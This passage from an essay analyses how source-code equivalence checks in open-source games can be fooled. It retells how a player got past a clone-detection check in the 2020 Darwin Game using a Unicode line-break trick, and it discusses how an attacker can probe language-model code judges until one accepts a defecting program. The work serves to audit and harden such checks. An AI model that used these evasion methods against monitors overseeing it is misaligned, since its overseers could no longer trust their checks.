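Even if Ada gives the moves extra weight, or insists that they stay exactly where they are, Cora can change `theirs` to `other` in the fourth line. Her program then compares its own text with something that isn't a text, finds a difference and defects. Counting characters doesn't help either, because a single `#` in front of `return COOPERATE` turns the line into a comment. The program then returns nothing, which many rules would treat as defection.

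Closeness also fails to carry over along a chain, as equivalence does. If Ben's program is within two tokens of Ada's and Dan's is within two tokens of Ben's, Dan's may be four tokens from Ada's. This matters if Ada keeps a list of accepted programs and adds anything close to a program already on it. Delete 30 tokens from her program, two at a time, and after fifteen steps this is left:

```
def play(me, other):
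    return DEFECT
```

Each program in the chain is close enough to the one before it, but the last always defects. If each step had been a sound rewrite, the last program would still have cooperated with Ada's.

Asking a language model whether an opponent will cooperate has a similar weakness, even though the model can consider what the code does. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The most accurate model, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time on the original code and 84.2% after the researchers replaced all the names in it with meaningless strings.

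Renaming therefore reduced the model's accuracy only slightly, but the model still misjudged between one in eight and one in six programs, even though nobody had written them to fool it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also ran games in which they told some model-driven players to mislead opponents through the presentation or logic of their code. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but Cora needs only one, and she can test candidate programs on the same model before she submits.

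### Plagiarism detectors

Tools for detecting copied code have existed for decades, but even a good one can be very easy for Cora to get past. These tools are meant to catch plagiarists, who change how a program looks while preserving what it does. Cora does the reverse, keeping a program's appearance and changing its behavior.

Luo, Ming and colleagues (2014), in *Semantics-Based Obfuscation-Resilient Binary Code Similarity Comparison with Applications to Software Plagiarism Detection*, built a detector called CoP. It splits the original program and the suspected copy into blocks, which are stretches of instructions without branches. For each result that a block of the original computes, a theorem prover looks for an equal result in a block of the suspected copy. CoP counts the two blocks as equivalent if the share of results with a match is above a threshold, which the researchers set at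 70%. It then finds the longest sequence of equivalent blocks that occurs in the same order in both programs, and divides its length by the length of the path through the original program.

This works well against plagiarists. The researchers disguised a web server's code in various ways and compared CoP with MOSS and JPlag, two detectors meant mainly for programming classes. These were some of the similarity scores, in percent:

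| Disguise | MOSS | JPlag | CoP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing comments and spacing | 47 | 62 | 100 |
| Replacing names, numbers and strings | 22 | 90 | 100 |
| Swapping the two branches of an `if` | 72 | 78 | 98 |
| Inserting bogus variables | 93 | 88 | 100 |

Independently written web servers scored below 2% on CoP, so it rarely mistakes unrelated programs for copies.

To get these results, Luo and colleagues gave up strict equivalence, because a plagiarist can defeat it by adding a little junk code. That makes CoP unsafe for Ada. Up to 30% of a block's results can be wrong, and one of those might be the move. CoP measures the match only against the original, so extra code in the suspect doesn't lower the score. It also follows both branches of every condition without checking whether the program can ever take them. Cora could put `return DEFECT` at the top, behind a condition that is always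 true, and leave Ada's whole program below it. Ada's code would never run, but CoP would still count its blocks as present.

In a plagiarism case, the plaintiff wants to know whether one program contains code from another. CoP gave version 1.6 of the compression program gzip a score of 99% against version 1.5, which is good evidence that the two releases share code. But Ada can't tell from such a score whether the remaining 1% changes a program's move.

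The table gives the smallest exploiter from the examples above for each loosening, in case its safety condition fails.

| Loosening | Honest variants gained | Safety condition | Smallest exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical text) | None | Only the text and the two inputs affect the move | The same text with a different library, file or setting |
| Spacing and comments | Extra spaces, blank lines, authors' notes | Ignore only what the language ignores | `return DEFECT` moved four spaces left |
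| Variable names | Different names for the same variables | Rename only the program's own variables, and keep them distinct | Last word changed to DEFECT, or the two moves swapped |
| Order of lines | Independent steps in another order | Neither line affects the other or can end the program | The two `return` lines swapped |
| Dead code | Copies with or without unused lines | The code never runs, or it always finishes and has no effect | An empty loop that runs forever when the texts match |
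| Proven equivalences | The same logic written differently | Every rule is sound, and both programs run the same search | A condition that an unsound rule evaluates wrongly |
| Free region | Authors with different strategies toward strangers | Free code can't run before the shared lines choose a move, or change their meaning | `COOPERATE = DEFECT` added at the end |
| Edit distance or similarity score | Small changes of any kind | Every program within the tolerance cooperates with Ada's, which fails here once one token may change | Last token changed to DEFECT (97.5% identical) |

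## The clone check that failed in the 2020 Darwin Game

In October 2020, ten LessWrong users agreed to enter a tournament with programs that were identical except for a free region at the end. One of them wrote a check meant to enforce the agreement. Another member, Multicore, got past the check and won the tournament.

### The game

The user lsusr ran the tournament and set out the rules in *The Darwin Game* (2020). On each turn, two programs each choose a whole number from 0 to 5. Each program earns its own number in points if the two numbers add up to 5 or less. Otherwise, both earn nothing. Two programs do best together when they take turns playing 2 and 3, which earns each of them an average of 2.5 points per turn. A program that always plays 3 earns 3 points per turn against an opponent that plays 2, but nothing against one that also plays 3.

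lsusr called this a variation on the Prisoner's Dilemma. A participant pointed out that it is really a bargaining game, in which two players divide a fixed sum and get nothing if they claim too much, and lsusr agreed. Cooperating here means sharing the 5 points evenly, and attacking means insisting on 3.

Each entrant started with 100 copies of their program in a common pool. In every round, lsusr's software paired the copies at random and had each pair play 100 turns. An entrant's share of all the points scored in that round became their share of the pool in the next. Small advantages compound, so a program that scores 2% above the average doubles its share in about 35 rounds.

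The programs knew the round number and could read each other's source code. Two copies of the same entry automatically got 2.5 points each per turn. The rules allowed entrants to make agreements outside the game. The 54 programs included some "silly bots" that lsusr added, such as one that always played 0.

### Clones with a payload

In an earlier game of this kind, a group of players recognized one another, shared points and attacked everyone else. They nearly took over the pool, but one member played both sides and exploited the rest. Vanilla_cabs, an entrant in the 2020 game, thought that reading source code would solve this problem, and proposed a program called CloneBot that would check whether its opponent had the same code.

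Members with fully identical programs would all tie, and Vanilla_cabs expected people to find that boring. So each CloneBot would include a payload, a function that its author could write freely but that would run only from an agreed round, which became round 90. Until then, the clones would share evenly with one another and treat outsiders more and more harshly. Once the outsiders were gone, the payloads would compete with one another.

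The payload also helped the clones cooperate. To alternate between 2 and 3 from the first turn, two programs have to agree on which of them starts with 3, and two identical deterministic programs cannot decide. lsusr declined to provide a tiebreaker, so the clones compared their payloads. Either the longer or the shorter one went first, depending on their lengths and on whether the round number was odd or even.

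Another entrant, Measure, publicly objected to the whole plan and asked potential members how surprised they would be if someone "managed to bypass the code checking and defect from the group".

Vanilla_cabs showed the code only to members. Multicore had intended to work from a public version. After learning there wouldn't be one, Multicore offered to join, already planning to get around the check. Of the ten members, eight submitted clones, one submitted nothing, and Multicore submitted a program called EarlyBirdMimicBot.

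### What the two rules were for

CloneBot's check first split both programs' texts into lines with Python's `splitlines` function, rejoined the lines with newline characters, and replaced every tab with four spaces. This made the check a little looser than an exact match. For example, two texts could match even if one used Windows line endings, which are two characters, and the other used Linux line endings, which are one.

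The check then applied two rules:

- The code before the payload had to be identical in both texts.
- Every line after that point had to start with at least eight spaces, unless it was blank.

The first rule was meant to ensure that both programs chose their moves the same way until round 90 and ran their payloads only after that. The second was meant to keep each author's own code inside the payload function. CloneBot's functions were indented four spaces and their contents eight, so a line indented fewer than eight spaces could end the payload function and start something else.

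A member could leave the shared code untouched and override it with code placed below it, as Cora did with `COOPERATE = DEFECT`. A second function called `move`, for example, would replace the first. An early version of CloneBot had this hole. Two members, philh and Taleuntum, each saw a way to use it and kept quiet, but Vanilla_cabs closed it before the deadline and neither found another.

philh then tried to get a new hole opened, by asking for permission to put some code outside the payload. Vanilla_cabs agreed to allow one exact line, `foo = 'bar'`, and philh couldn't think of anything harmful to do with it.

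### How Multicore got past the check

Vanilla_cabs released the final check on a Friday, two days before entries closed. Multicore wanted to pass it while running different code from the first round, and later described the attempts in a comment on *The Darwin Game*.

The first idea was to find a character that Python would treat as a newline but the check would not. Code that the check treated as one long, properly indented line could then be several lines in Python, some of them with too little indentation. Multicore had noticed that the check split the code at newline characters, and tried a form feed, an old control character that makes a printer start a new page. But `splitlines` also splits at form feeds, so the clean-up turned them all into newlines and the program failed the check.

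Multicore next read the C code of Python's tokenizer, looking for any other way to make Python start a new line or reduce the indentation unnoticed, but found none.

A third approach relied on the tokenizer's complicated rules for tabs. The check replaced each tab with four spaces, so a mixture of tabs and spaces might pass the check but change which lines belonged to an `if` or an `else`, making the payload run early. This failed too, because Python 3 rejects any mixture whose meaning depends on the width of a tab. Multicore thought it might have worked in Python 2.

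The next morning, Multicore reversed the first idea and looked for a character that `splitlines` treats as a line break but Python itself doesn't. Multicore found several in an online discussion, including the group separator, a control character with the code 0x1D, which worked.

A much simplified clone shows how:

```
    def move(self, previous):
        # choose a move
        if self.round < 90:
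            return SHARED(previous)
        return self.payload(previous)
    def payload(self, previous):
        return STRATEGY(previous)
```

SHARED stands for the strategy that all the clones have in common, and STRATEGY for the author's own. Now replace the newlines at the ends of the second, third, fourth and fifth lines with group separators. The clean-up turns them back into newlines, so the check compares exactly the text above and finds that it matches. Python, however, treats a group separator inside a comment as part of the comment. The comment that starts on the second line therefore continues until the next real newline, which comes after `def payload(self, previous):`. Python is left with this:

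```
    def move(self, previous):
        # choose a move (and all the other shared code)
        return STRATEGY(previous)
```

The last line starts with eight spaces, so it satisfies the second rule. But it is now part of `move`, and it runs from the first round.

Python's developers already knew about the behavior that made this possible. Reedy (2014) had pointed out on Python's bug tracker that the manual was wrong, because `splitlines` also splits at eight characters besides the usual line endings. Python's *document what exactly str.splitlines() splits on*, a correction to the manual for version 3.4, listed the group separator, and the tournament ran on a later version, 3.6.9. The function follows the Unicode standard's definition of a line break. The Python developer lemburg (2018) explained that parsers for ordinary text files usually recognize only the common line endings, so using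 `splitlines` in them is a mistake. Re: Factor's *Split Lines* (2025) reports that this behavior still causes problems for programmers.

Multicore spent more than eight hours on the bypass. The program passed both Multicore's own tests and the official tool that Vanilla_cabs had given members to check their entries. The tool couldn't catch a program that exploited a flaw in the check, because such a program is designed to pass. A participant who had searched for holes in much the same places said afterwards that they had missed or dismissed this kind of character because they hadn't thought of comments.

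### A traitor that cooperated

EarlyBirdMimicBot used the clones' own function to share points evenly with them until round 90. After that, it would have treated them like any other opponent, as the agreement allowed. It never defected against the programs running the check, so it was not an exploiter by the definition used so far.

Multicore's program broke the other half of the agreement, which was to become harsher toward outsiders. A clone that attacks by playing 3 earns nothing if its opponent also plays 3. The clones gave up these points to drive outsiders out of the pool. Multicore's program kept cooperating with outsiders that would cooperate, so it benefited from the clones' attacks without giving up the same points.

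The clones' check did not guarantee that every program it accepted would behave as the clones did against every opponent until round 90. They needed this guarantee because a program's share of the pool in the Darwin Game depended partly on how its partners treated everyone else. In a single match, it would be enough for every accepted program to cooperate with yours.

### What happened in the tournament

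lsusr ran the game three times, because the first two runs contained mistakes:

| Run | Mistake | The eight clones | Multicore's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Programs received wrong information about the round and their opponent's moves | One of them won | Died in round 243 |
| Second | One program left out | Died in rounds 42 to 60 | Finished first |
| Official | None reported | Died in rounds 43 to 49 | Won, outlasting its last rival in round 1208 |

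In the official run, Measure's program led for the first 20 rounds and Multicore's program overtook it between rounds 21 and 40, according to the concluding post of *The Darwin Game*. All the clones were dead well before round 90, so none of their payloads ran. The part of Multicore's program that would have turned against the clones never ran either.

The first run went differently because of two bugs that lsusr describes in *The Mutant Game*. Each program received its own previous move in place of its opponent's, and the round number was always 0. The agreement among the clones therefore never expired. The clones also stopped sharing points evenly. In each pair, one got 300 points and the other 200, and the same one came out ahead every time because the round number never changed.

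Multicore's program was in first place at round 30 of that run, with 1,013 copies against 950 for the best clone. A later post in *The Mutant Game* (2020) reports that every program outside the clone team had died by round 46. Multicore's program then had no outsiders to cooperate with and competed as just another clone. The contest now depended on which clones got the 300 points against which others, and Taleuntum's clone won.

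### How much the bypass mattered

Multicore's program had other advantages. It was designed to simulate simple opponents and play the best reply to them. Multicore had also persuaded two people to enter programs that would give in to his program after two turns. In the early rounds, the program gave way to opponents that kept playing 3, which earned it 2 points a turn, while standing firm would have earned it nothing.

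The simulation contributed almost nothing. Multicore was so worried about malicious code that the program simulated only opponents with at most two opening parentheses in their source. After reading the other entries, Multicore found that only the two planted helpers had met this condition, and concluded that the program hadn't needed simulation anyway. The helpers died in rounds 6 and 7 of the official run, so they could only have helped early on. Giving way to attackers probably mattered more. In a comment in *The Darwin Game* (2020) about the opening rounds of the second run, Multicore guessed that giving way accounted for "a decent chunk" of the program's edge.

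The best evidence for the bypass is the timing. In the second run, Multicore's share was slipping until about round 10, then began to rise quickly when the clones started to become more hostile to outsiders. Multicore's program also changed its strategy at round 10, which makes the cause less certain, but in the discussion of *The Darwin Game* Multicore thought the clones' hostility was more important.

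According to a comment in *The Darwin Game* on the later rounds of that run, the clones and the outsiders wore each other down while Multicore's program cooperated with both and pulled ahead. Before lsusr published the official results, a participant used similar reasoning to predict, with 80% confidence, that Multicore's program would overtake Measure's before round 100. It did so by round 40.

The first run also fits this explanation. The round number was stuck at 0, so the clones presumably never reached the stage at which they were supposed to turn on outsiders, and Multicore's program led only narrowly. But this is weak evidence because the bugs disrupted so much else.

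A direct test would be to rerun the official game with only Multicore's bypass disabled. lsusr published the code, and Multicore listed "Who wins without me?" among the questions worth trying, but didn't expect to get around to it. Measure's early lead shows that a program could do very well without fooling the clones, so Multicore might conceivably have won without the bypass. I think the bypass mattered more than any of Multicore's other advantages, but three runs, two of them faulty, aren't enough to tell how much more.

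Despite this uncertainty, the check was unsound, because a program passed it while breaking the agreement. This would be true even if Multicore had come last. The tournament is much weaker evidence of how often people will attack such a check. At least three of the ten members planned to cheat, but they were playing a game for fun, and several said they enjoyed the plotting. People with a contract or a reputation at stake might be more honest, or might try harder to cheat if they could make money from it.

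### Repairs

One member had suggested before the deadline that the whole payload should fit on a single line, with semicolons between the instructions. After Multicore's confession, they regretted that the team hadn't adopted the idea, but wondered whether it would have annoyed many members into leaving. Vanilla_cabs shared that worry and also feared that some members would submit programs that didn't work.

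Both were good reasons to hesitate, because the team had thought it needed at least six members. The rule might not have worked, either. In the simplified clone above, an author could replace only the newlines at the ends of the second and third lines. This would comment out the test for round 90 and the line below it but leave the call to the payload. The payload would then run from the first round, and a single line of Python can hold a lot of code.

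The same member proposed the simpler repair of no longer using `splitlines`. Another participant doubted this would help, since the check still had to find lines with too little indentation after the payload began, and `splitlines` seemed as good as any other tool for that. The reply was that only the comparison of the shared code had to change.

This seems right, because the two rules fail in opposite directions. The indentation check is unsafe if it misses a line break that Python recognizes. It can safely split at too many characters, since at worst it rejects an honest payload containing an odd character. Comparing the shared code is unsafe if the check treats a character as a line break when Python doesn't, because this erases a difference that changes what the program does. The check should therefore convert Windows line endings to ordinary newlines before the comparison and leave every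 other character alone. Comparing the output of Python's tokenizer would also have exposed Multicore's program, because half of the shared code would have shown up as a comment.

These repairs deal with the hole that Multicore found. The member who proposed them said the episode made them suspect there were other holes.

### The planted flaw

Vanilla_cabs had known from the beginning about the first hole, which let members redefine functions, and used it to test whether members could be trusted. Vanilla_cabs planned to ask anyone who reported it to search for subtler flaws.

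Vanilla_cabs recalled showing the code early to three members. Two of them, philh and Taleuntum, said nothing about the hole. The third, Lanrian, reported it, but only late in the week. By then Vanilla_cabs suspected a trick, because Lanrian had asked for changes that would make the clones easier for other programs to simulate. The suggestion turned out to be sincere, but at the time Vanilla_cabs didn't trust Lanrian enough to hand over the search, even though Lanrian was the only one of the three who had passed the test.

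The test was also hard to interpret when someone didn't report the flaw. When asked whether the code was airtight, philh answered, "I don't see anything I want to flag," and Vanilla_cabs estimated an 80% chance that philh was hiding something. Taleuntum suspected a test and claimed to have been too busy to review the code. An honest member who had missed the flaw could have given either answer.

Multicore, who joined later and wasn't among the three, sent Vanilla_cabs notes on other parts of the code but deliberately avoided commenting on its security. Vanilla_cabs had assumed that late arrivals were no more likely to cheat than early ones, and in any case felt unable to turn anyone away because the team was so close to its minimum size.

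## Finding out whether a check does what it claims

The clone team showed its check to a few members and waited to see who would report a flaw, which revealed more about the members than about the check. Ada can do better. Suppose her check splits both texts into tokens, renames the variables, deletes dead code and compares the results. Before submitting her program, she asks an auditor, Faye, to examine the check. Faye can work in this order:

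1. State exactly which relation the check claims to test.
2. List everything that has to work for the answer to be right.
3. Compare how the check and the interpreter read the same text.
4. Require a proof for every rewrite.
5. Search for exploiters.
6. Measure how many honest variants the check rejects.

The search for exploiters comes late because it can prove a check unsound but not sound. By then Faye also has a better idea of where to look.

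### What the check claims

Ada says that her check accepts any program "equivalent" to hers, but that word has several meanings. In *EquiBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked language models whether pairs of programs were equivalent, and they had to define the term differently for different kinds of code. Two programs for graphics chips counted as equivalent if they computed the same mathematical result, ignoring rounding errors. Two pieces of machine code did if they left the same bits in certain registers, whatever they did elsewhere. Either definition could be unsafe for Ada, because Cora could make her move depend on a rounding error or store it in a register that the definition leaves out.

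Tools that check compilers often test a different relation, called refinement. Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) present one such tool in *Alive2*, for LLVM, an open-source compiler for C, C++, Rust and other languages. The tool compares a function before and after LLVM optimizes it, and checks that the new version refines the old one, meaning that for every input it does only things the old version could also have done. Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1* that equivalence would be the wrong test, because compilers often change the meaning of code in ways the language allows.

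Refinement works in only one direction, which can hurt Ada. Some languages leave certain operations undefined, such as dividing by zero in C, and a program that performs one may do anything. If Ada's program performed an undefined operation whenever it met a copy of itself, a program that defects against copies would count as a refinement of hers. Refinement is the same as equivalence only if nothing in the programs is random or undefined, so Ada would have to establish that first.

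Faye could audit this claim: "If my check accepts a program, that program and mine both finish and return the same move whenever they receive the same two texts. The order of the texts doesn't affect the check's answer." As we saw earlier, if this claim is true, the check accepts only programs that cooperate with Ada's.

### What Ada has to trust

Ada's check relies on the tokenizer, the steps that rename variables and delete code, the library that both players share, and the interpreter that runs the programs. A fault in any of them could let an exploiter through. If she adds an automated prover, she has to trust that as well.

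Lopes and colleagues give such a list for Alive2. It includes the tool's own 23,000 lines of code, the automated prover Z3, and the part of LLVM that reads program files. They wrote their own versions of several standard analyses instead of using LLVM's, because they were testing LLVM. They found six bugs that made Z3 give wrong answers and six that made it crash while they were developing the tool. A crash would at worst make Ada's check reject an honest program, but a wrong answer could make it accept an exploiter.

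A proof rules out errors only in the parts of a program it covers. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that it preserves the meaning of programs. When researchers tested it on random programs generated by Csmith, they found errors in parts the proof did not cover. Faye should therefore ask which lines of Ada's check a proof applies to, and spend most of her time on the others.

### Two readings of the same text

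Faye can give the same text to the check's tokenizer and to the interpreter and compare the results. Unicode has room for about 1.1 million characters, so testing each one in a comment, in a string, between two tokens and at the start of a line takes about 4.5 million short texts, few enough for an ordinary computer. This test would have found the line-break mismatch that Multicore used, but it could miss a mismatch that needs two unusual characters together.

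Two tools can also split code into the same tokens but interpret it differently. LLVM's `select` instruction picks one of two values, but its specification was vague about what happens when a value is invalid. Lopes and colleagues counted at least five possible rules and found several of them in use in different parts of LLVM. As a result, LLVM turned some correct programs into incorrect ones.

People can misread code too. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) summarizes an attack called Trojan Source, which Boucher and Anderson described. Unicode includes invisible characters that control text direction for languages such as Arabic and Hebrew. These characters can make an editor display tokens in a different order from the one in the file, and most compilers accept them in comments and strings. Cora could use them to make `return DEFECT` look like part of a comment when it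 is code. Ada's check works on the stored characters, so the attack wouldn't affect it, but it could mislead Faye or anyone who approves programs for a list of accepted partners. These readers should read the code as a list of tokens, or refuse files that contain these characters.

Even a correct reading of the source doesn't help if the game runs different code. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that adds a back door whenever it compiles the login program. The compiler also copies this behavior into any new version of itself that it compiles, so the source of both programs can look clean.

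If a game runs compiled programs, the referee should compile them from the same source that the checks compare. Otherwise Cora could submit Ada's source together with a compiled program that defects. This approach requires trusting the compiler as well.

David A. Wheeler proposed a compiler test called diverse double-compiling. You compile the suspect compiler's source with a second, independent compiler, then use the result to compile the same source again. You also compile the source with the suspect compiler itself. If compilation involves no randomness, the two final files should be identical. A match shows that the suspect compiler does what its source describes, unless both compilers contain the same trick.

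### Running the text that the check compared

So far, Ada's check compares standard forms, but the game runs the original texts. Suppose instead that the referee normalizes every submission, gives the programs only the standard forms to read, and runs those standard forms. Ada can then go back to the exact-match program. If Cora's submission has the same standard form as Ada's, the referee runs the same code for both players and both programs cooperate, regardless of how Cora's original text would have behaved.

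This protects Ada even if the normalizer is unsound. Suppose it wrongly deletes the endless loop that Cora added before `return COOPERATE`. Earlier, that mistake let an exploiter pass the check. Now the program that plays also lacks the loop, so it cooperates. Similarly, if lsusr had run the text that the clones' check compared, Multicore's special characters would have become real line breaks, and his program would have been an ordinary clone until round 90.

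A faulty normalizer can still do harm by turning Ada's program into one that outsiders can exploit, for instance by swapping its two moves. Ada can protect herself by running the normalizer, reading the result and submitting that, as long as normalizing it again doesn't change it.

The method needs a standard form, so it can't help a check that measures similarity. It also does nothing about code in a free region, which differs from player to player. The interpreter and the shared library still have to treat identical texts identically. Ada can't adopt the method on her own, because it changes the rules of the game.

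### A proof for every rewrite

If the referee runs the original texts, Ada's safety depends on each rewrite her check performs. For every program the check accepts, Faye can ask for a certificate listing the rewrites that turn Ada's text into the other program's, with the rule and the place in the code for each. A short separate program replays the list. If a bug in the search produces a wrong list, the replay fails and the check rejects the program. Ada therefore has to trust only the replay program and the rules, not the search.

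Lopes and colleagues describe earlier tools that work in a similar way. The compiler supplies hints about what it changed, which don't have to be correct because the tool checks them. With enough hints, the tool can do most of its work by comparing text.

Even rules that look obvious need proof. Computers distinguish between 0.0 and −0.0, and adding 0.0 to −0.0 gives 0.0. A rule that rewrites x + 0.0 as x is therefore wrong when x is −0.0, and Lopes and colleagues found a mistake of this kind in LLVM. Cora could use such a rule just as she used the faulty square-root rule, because Python's `copysign` function distinguishes the two zeros. For the functions it can analyze, Alive2 either proves that the new version refines the old one or gives inputs for which it doesn't.

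### How often such tools fail

LLVM's developers intend its optimizations to preserve the meaning of every program, and they maintain a large collection of tests. About 36,000 functions in the collection test the kind of optimization that Alive2 can examine. The tests seldom fail, but they mostly compare the optimized code with the text a developer expected.

Alive2 reported 121 failures when Lopes and colleagues ran the same functions through it. Fifteen came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests that fail by design when an outside tool runs them, which leaves 106. In 43 of these, the optimization was wrong if an input or constant was undefined. The researchers reported 47 bugs to LLVM's developers, excluding some already known, and 28 had fixes by the time the paper came out.

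They also compiled five ordinary programs, including the database SQLite and the compression program gzip, and tried to verify the functions that LLVM had changed. The results for all five add up as follows:

| Result | Pairs of functions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved correct | 5,364 | 22% |
| Found incorrect | 84 | 0.3% |
| Ran out of time or memory | 5,934 | 24% |
| Used a feature that Alive2 doesn't support | 12,840 | 53% |

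Of the pairs with a definite answer, 1.5% were incorrect. Most of the 84 failures came from a single faulty rewrite, so this figure doesn't measure the share of LLVM's rules that are wrong. The researchers had spent more than a year finding and helping to fix other bugs before this experiment, and they expected an earlier run would have found many more. For Ada, the number of faulty rules matters more than how often they come up in ordinary code, because Cora can deliberately write a program that uses one.

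Alive2 also misses errors. Lopes and colleagues picked 36 known LLVM bugs at random, and the tool detected 29. Of the seven it missed, five involved an assumption about memory, one involved an infinite loop, and one involved a loop that exits only after about 65,000 iterations.

The researchers accepted these gaps because compiler developers would stop using a tool that raised many false alarms. They designed Alive2 to avoid false alarms, even if that meant missing some bugs. It follows each loop for a limited number of rounds and ignores any run that goes on longer. Ada needs the opposite priority. If she used Alive2 as her check, Cora's endless loop would probably pass, because Alive2 examines only runs that return a result. Ada would have to treat "found no error within the limit" as a rejection.

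### Searching for exploiters

Faye can search for exploiters without deciding whether two programs are equivalent. She can generate a candidate, run Ada's check on it and, if the check accepts it, play it against Ada's program. If the candidate defects, she has found a false acceptance.

Faye can start with small changes to Ada's program, which has 40 tokens, 20 of them different. Replacing any token with another of the 20, deleting a token or inserting one gives about 1,600 programs, and making two such changes gives about 1.3 million. She can try them all, along with every change of indentation.

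Small programs can expose real faults. In *Alive2 Part 2*, Lopes and Regehr recall using an older version of their tool, Alive, to verify how LLVM optimized automatically generated functions of three instructions. They found several bugs in the LLVM of the time.

But Cora's square-root trick needs more than two new tokens, and a blind search would take very long to find it. Faye should also read the check, work out what each step ignores, and try to write a program in which that detail decides the move. For example, if the check deletes loops whose results are never used, she can try a loop that never ends, and if it simplifies arithmetic, she can look for numbers for which the simplified version gives a different result.

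When a search for flaws in a check finds none, the strength of that evidence depends on how good the searcher is. Ada can test Faye's skill by withholding some known exploiters' tricks from her and planting the matching flaws in copies of the check. If Faye finds eight of ten planted flaws, her failure to find one in the real check is stronger evidence that it has none than if she finds two. It still isn't proof, because a real flaw may be harder to find than the planted ones.

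### What a thousand tests can establish

Suppose Faye tests a program by running it and Ada's program on the same random inputs, and the two agree every time. If they disagree on a share p of all such inputs, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n tests without a disagreement, she can say with 95% confidence that the programs disagree on less than about 3/n of such inputs, or 0.3% for 1,000 tests.

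The result is correct, but it applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. As we saw, an exploiter can agree with Ada's program on every input except Ada's own text, which the exploiter's author knows. If Faye draws 40 tokens at random from the 20 that Ada uses, the chance of getting Ada's program is about 1 in 10⁵². The exploiter's true rate of disagreement is then far below 0.3%, as the test indicates, but it still defects when it plays against Ada's program.

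More careful test generation doesn't always settle the question either. *CodeWalk* (2026) describes new tests for 852 pairs of programs that an existing dataset labeled non-equivalent. Two methods generated the tests, and both confirmed a difference in only 159 pairs. Some of the other labels may have been wrong, and some tests may have missed a real difference, but a test that finds no difference can't show which happened.

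### Testing the actual encounter

The most useful way to test a given candidate is to play the game. Faye can run the candidate against Ada's program and observe the move. One run is enough if both programs are deterministic and receive exactly what they will receive in the real game, including their own texts.

As we saw, Ada's program can't easily do this during the game, because two copies of it would run each other forever. She might break the loop by testing opponents against a simplified version of her program that leaves out the test. Cora can then submit this:

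```
if OPPONENT == SIMPLIFIED_VERSION:
    return COOPERATE
else:
    return DEFECT
```

It cooperates in the test and defects against Ada's real program.

A program may be able to detect a test from any difference it can read, such as the clock, a file name, the number of rounds left, or its own text if the tester has modified it. Faye should therefore use the game's own software with the same settings. If the test allows one second and the game allows ten, a candidate can wait five seconds before it moves. Faye should reject any candidate that runs out of time, since she hasn't learned which move it makes.

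One run isn't enough to test a program that makes random moves. A program that defects 10% of the time passes a single test 90% of the time, and Faye needs 29 tests to reduce its chance of passing them all below 5%. If the game generates its random numbers from a fixed starting value that Faye can reproduce, the program is effectively deterministic for this test.

### Language models as judges

A language model can read a program without running it, and can detect things that no rewrite rule covers. The newest results on simple changes look very good. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) applies up to five small edits to each of a set of short Python programs. Some edits preserve the meaning, such as renaming a variable, and others change it, such as swapping plus and minus. The best of five models, Qwen3-235B, classified equivalence correctly for 99.69% of 4,500 pairs when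 prompted to reason step by step and given an example, and for 88.02% without either.

Even 99.69% accuracy means 14 mistakes. Some models may also reach the right answer for the wrong reason. Mistral-Small-24B judged 94.71% of the pairs correctly, but when asked which edit had changed the meaning, it picked the correct one only 54.44% of the time.

The test also leaves out the edits that Ada has most reason to fear. To be sure of their labels, Saghatchian and colleagues kept a meaning-changing edit only if it made the program fail at least one of its tests. An edit that matters only for one unusual input would usually have been dropped, because the program would still pass them all.

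Models do worse on programs that different people wrote independently. In *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026) took solutions to programming-contest problems in C++, Java and Python, and paired correct ones with each other and with incorrect ones. The best model overall, o4-mini, classified 5.5% of the non-equivalent pairs as equivalent for the easiest problems and 33.3% for the hardest. It was also more likely to classify two programs as equivalent if their code looked similar, even after the researchers controlled for difficulty, length and language.

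Sun and colleagues asked o4-mini about each of 900 pairs three times, and its answers were inconsistent for 162 of them. This would be a problem for Ada even without an exploiter, because her program might accept Ben's copy of it while his copy rejects her program. She would then cooperate while he defects.

The researchers then gave 81 pairs that o4-mini had repeatedly got wrong to two other models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three models failed on 24 of them. This doesn't show how the other two would do overall, since the pairs were chosen because o4-mini had failed on them. Some of the labels may also have been wrong. When the researchers closely examined 72 of the 81 pairs, they found problems with the supposedly correct answer in 17. Still, asking three models instead of one doesn't remove every shared mistake.

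Overall accuracy can hide how often a model accepts non-equivalent programs, which is what matters to Ada. In EquiBench, which has 2,400 pairs of programs, o3-mini had the highest overall accuracy of 17 models, at 78.0%. On the code for graphics chips, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slightly more accurate than o3-mini, at 62.3% against 59.0%. But it accepted 38% of the non-equivalent pairs there, while o3-mini accepted only 9.5%. For that code, o3-mini would have been much safer to rely on, though it also rejected nearly three quarters of the equivalent pairs.

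For these non-equivalent pairs, Li and colleagues had taken code from two different programs. They also ran a test closer to an attack, using an equivalent pair that o3-mini had judged correctly. They removed one line from one of the programs, a command that makes the chip's parallel threads wait for one another. Without it, some threads may read data before others have finished writing it. They separately tried removing another such line, and o3-mini called both altered programs equivalent to the original. After a hint about the missing commands, it judged both correctly. Two examples with one model aren't enough to estimate an error rate, but they show that a model that usually rejects unrelated programs can miss a small change.

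Even if a judge had the same error rate on exploiters as on ordinary programs, that rate would understate Ada's risk, because Cora chooses what to submit. Suppose the judge is a model that accepts 1% of the exploiters Cora writes, independently of one another. If she writes 100 and tests them privately on the same model, she has a 63% chance of finding at least one that passes, which she can then submit. With 500, her chance is over 99%. She can also study the model's mistakes and write programs that resemble them, which should raise the 1%.

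*LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a review of research on models that evaluate code, warns that subtle alterations can lead these models to accept malicious programs. It also discusses attackers who tamper with a model's training data so that a harmless-looking phrase later changes its verdict. Ada couldn't find such a phrase by measuring the model's accuracy on ordinary code.

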